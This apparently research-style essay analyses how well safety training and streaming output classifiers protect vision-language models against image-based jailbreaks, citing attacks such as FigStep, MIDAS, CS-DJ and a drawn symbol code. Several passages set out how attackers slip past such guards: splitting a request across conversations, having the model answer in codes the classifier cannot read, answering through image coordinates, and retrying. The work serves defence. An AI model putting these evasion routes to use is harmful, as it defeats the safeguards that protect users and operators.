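Safety training on images can protect a model against attacks outside its training data. Neither VLGuard nor SPA-VL was designed around FigStep's numbered lists, yet training on VLGuard stopped FigStep on LLaVA, and training on SPA-VL stopped nearly all attacks that used pictures of text. Zong and colleagues also removed all privacy examples from a small version of VLGuard, and a model trained on it still refused every harmful picture about privacy.

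These are fairly similar to the training data, though. VLGuard contains memes and advertisements, many of which include words, so forbidden requests written in pictures were not entirely new to the model. Safety training also extends more easily to a subject missing from the training data than to a missing disguise, because the model can still read what the user wants when only the subject is new. The tests of MML on Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a reason for caution, because any training against the computer encoding had not carried over to other disguises.

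Cross-modal reasoning attacks are even further from what VLGuard covers. Zong and colleagues built the dataset around two situations: a harmful picture with any text, and a harmless picture with a harmful instruction. Neither requires the model to refuse a picture and an instruction that are harmful only in combination. The dataset pairs the same picture with different instructions, but has no matching set that pairs the same instruction with different pictures. A developer who wants to cover COMET would need both, as would a fair test of an input guard.

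OpenAI's training for GPT-4V, which replaced harmful phrases with pictures, was an early step in this direction, but each example required the model to infer only one missing phrase.

Whether attackers can just switch to new attacks depends partly on how quickly developers respond. Fine-tuning a small model takes under an hour, so computing power need not be the obstacle, and searches such as IDEATOR and TreeTeaming can supply new training examples. Repeated rounds of training should make attacks harder, but each round could also teach the model a new shortcut. Developers would therefore have to test the model after every round on reworded versions of both forbidden and harmless questions to check what it had learned.

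### Reading the answer as it appears

An output classifier doesn't need to know the disguise. It reads what the model writes and estimates whether the text is harmful. A streaming classifier does this while the model is still writing, which means that the user doesn't have to wait for a complete answer to pass inspection. If y₁, …, yₜ are the tokens written so far, and C is the classifier's estimate of harm, the system stops the answer at the first token where

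C(y₁, …, yₜ) > θ.

A lower threshold θ catches harmful text sooner but also interrupts more harmless answers. With the lemonade rule, a list with quantities of lemon juice, sugar and water should trigger a stop, but the word "lemon" alone should not.

The classifier can still react if the model works out a hidden request halfway through its answer, which is an advantage over a defence such as JRS-Rem that acts only before the first word. The classifier has to keep checking until the answer ends, because attacks such as MIDAS delay the first clearly forbidden words.

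*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* includes a small test of this defence. Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, on answers to their drawn symbol code. It flagged most of the answers that complied with the forbidden request and rarely flagged refusals. They attribute the compliant answers it missed partly to the classifier's small size and partly to judges wrongly labelling some answers as compliant.

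So a text classifier can catch a request that arrived as coloured shapes without seeing the shapes. The guard has about 2% as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the models in the study, so reading each token should take the guard only a small fraction of the computation that Qwen3-VL-32B needs to write it.

The test was easy in two ways. Refusals are the easiest harmless answers to recognise because they usually say that the model won't help. Azulay and colleagues left out partial answers and misunderstandings, and they didn't report how often the guard blocks ordinary answers about chemistry, medicine or computer security. That rate would largely determine whether the defence is practical. The attack also asks the model to print the decoded request before carrying it out, so the answer contains the forbidden request in plain words. The replaced-object pictures and the riddles would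 be a harder test if the answer didn't state the hidden request so clearly.

False alarms can accumulate in a streaming system because it makes a new decision at every token. If each decision had an independent false-alarm probability f, a harmless answer of n tokens would be interrupted with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 0.0001 and 500 tokens, this is about 5%. The true figure should be lower because consecutive decisions depend on nearly the same text, but a classifier that is right on 99.99% of tokens could still annoy many users.

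Azulay and colleagues cite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) as evidence that larger efforts can detect unsafe answers accurately. They recommend output classifiers as one layer among several. Using more than one layer seems right, since the symbol-code test measured detection on finished attacks and did not let an attacker adapt to the guard.

### What an answer check can miss

The defence depends on harmful answers containing readable harmful text, and some answers to questions about pictures don't. If a photograph shows lemons on the left and sugar on the right, an answer can refer to "the fruit on the left" and "the powder on the right", and a classifier given only the text may not recognise a recipe. The problem is worse when the user asks for a point or a box on the image, because the answer may be only coordinates. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues found that models also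 refuse such requests less often. An output classifier for a VLM therefore needs the picture as well as the answer, at least in these cases.

A user can also gather harmful instructions from several answers. To take a harmless example, one conversation might cover how much juice a lemon contains, another how to dissolve sugar in cold water, and a third the best balance of sweet and sour. None of the answers is a lemonade recipe, but the user can combine them into one. CS-DJ already splits a request into narrower questions. A developer can run the classifier on the whole conversation, but this doesn't help if the user starts a new one for each question. Checking across conversations would catch more, but it would considerably reduce privacy and increase false alarms.

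An attacker can also hide an answer by having the model write it in a form that the classifier can't read. The argument of Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt applies again, because a capable model can write in many more codes than a guard with 0.6 billion parameters is likely to understand. The defender can block any answer that the guard can't interpret, which is less practical to do with inputs. This would mainly affect programmers who legitimately work with encoded data.

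Small gaps in a guard matter more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack gets a forbidden answer on 60% of tries and the guard catches 90% of those answers, so 6% of tries get through. If the tries were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. This figure is probably too high for repeats of one attack, because the guard would often miss or catch the same kind of answer each time.

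Commercial services already combine safety training with other safeguards, but *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 52.8% on leading commercial models. Layers help most when they fail on different requests, and an attacker will look for requests on which they all fail. An operator that keeps records has an advantage over the attacker, because every answer the classifier blocks is also a warning about the user who requested it.
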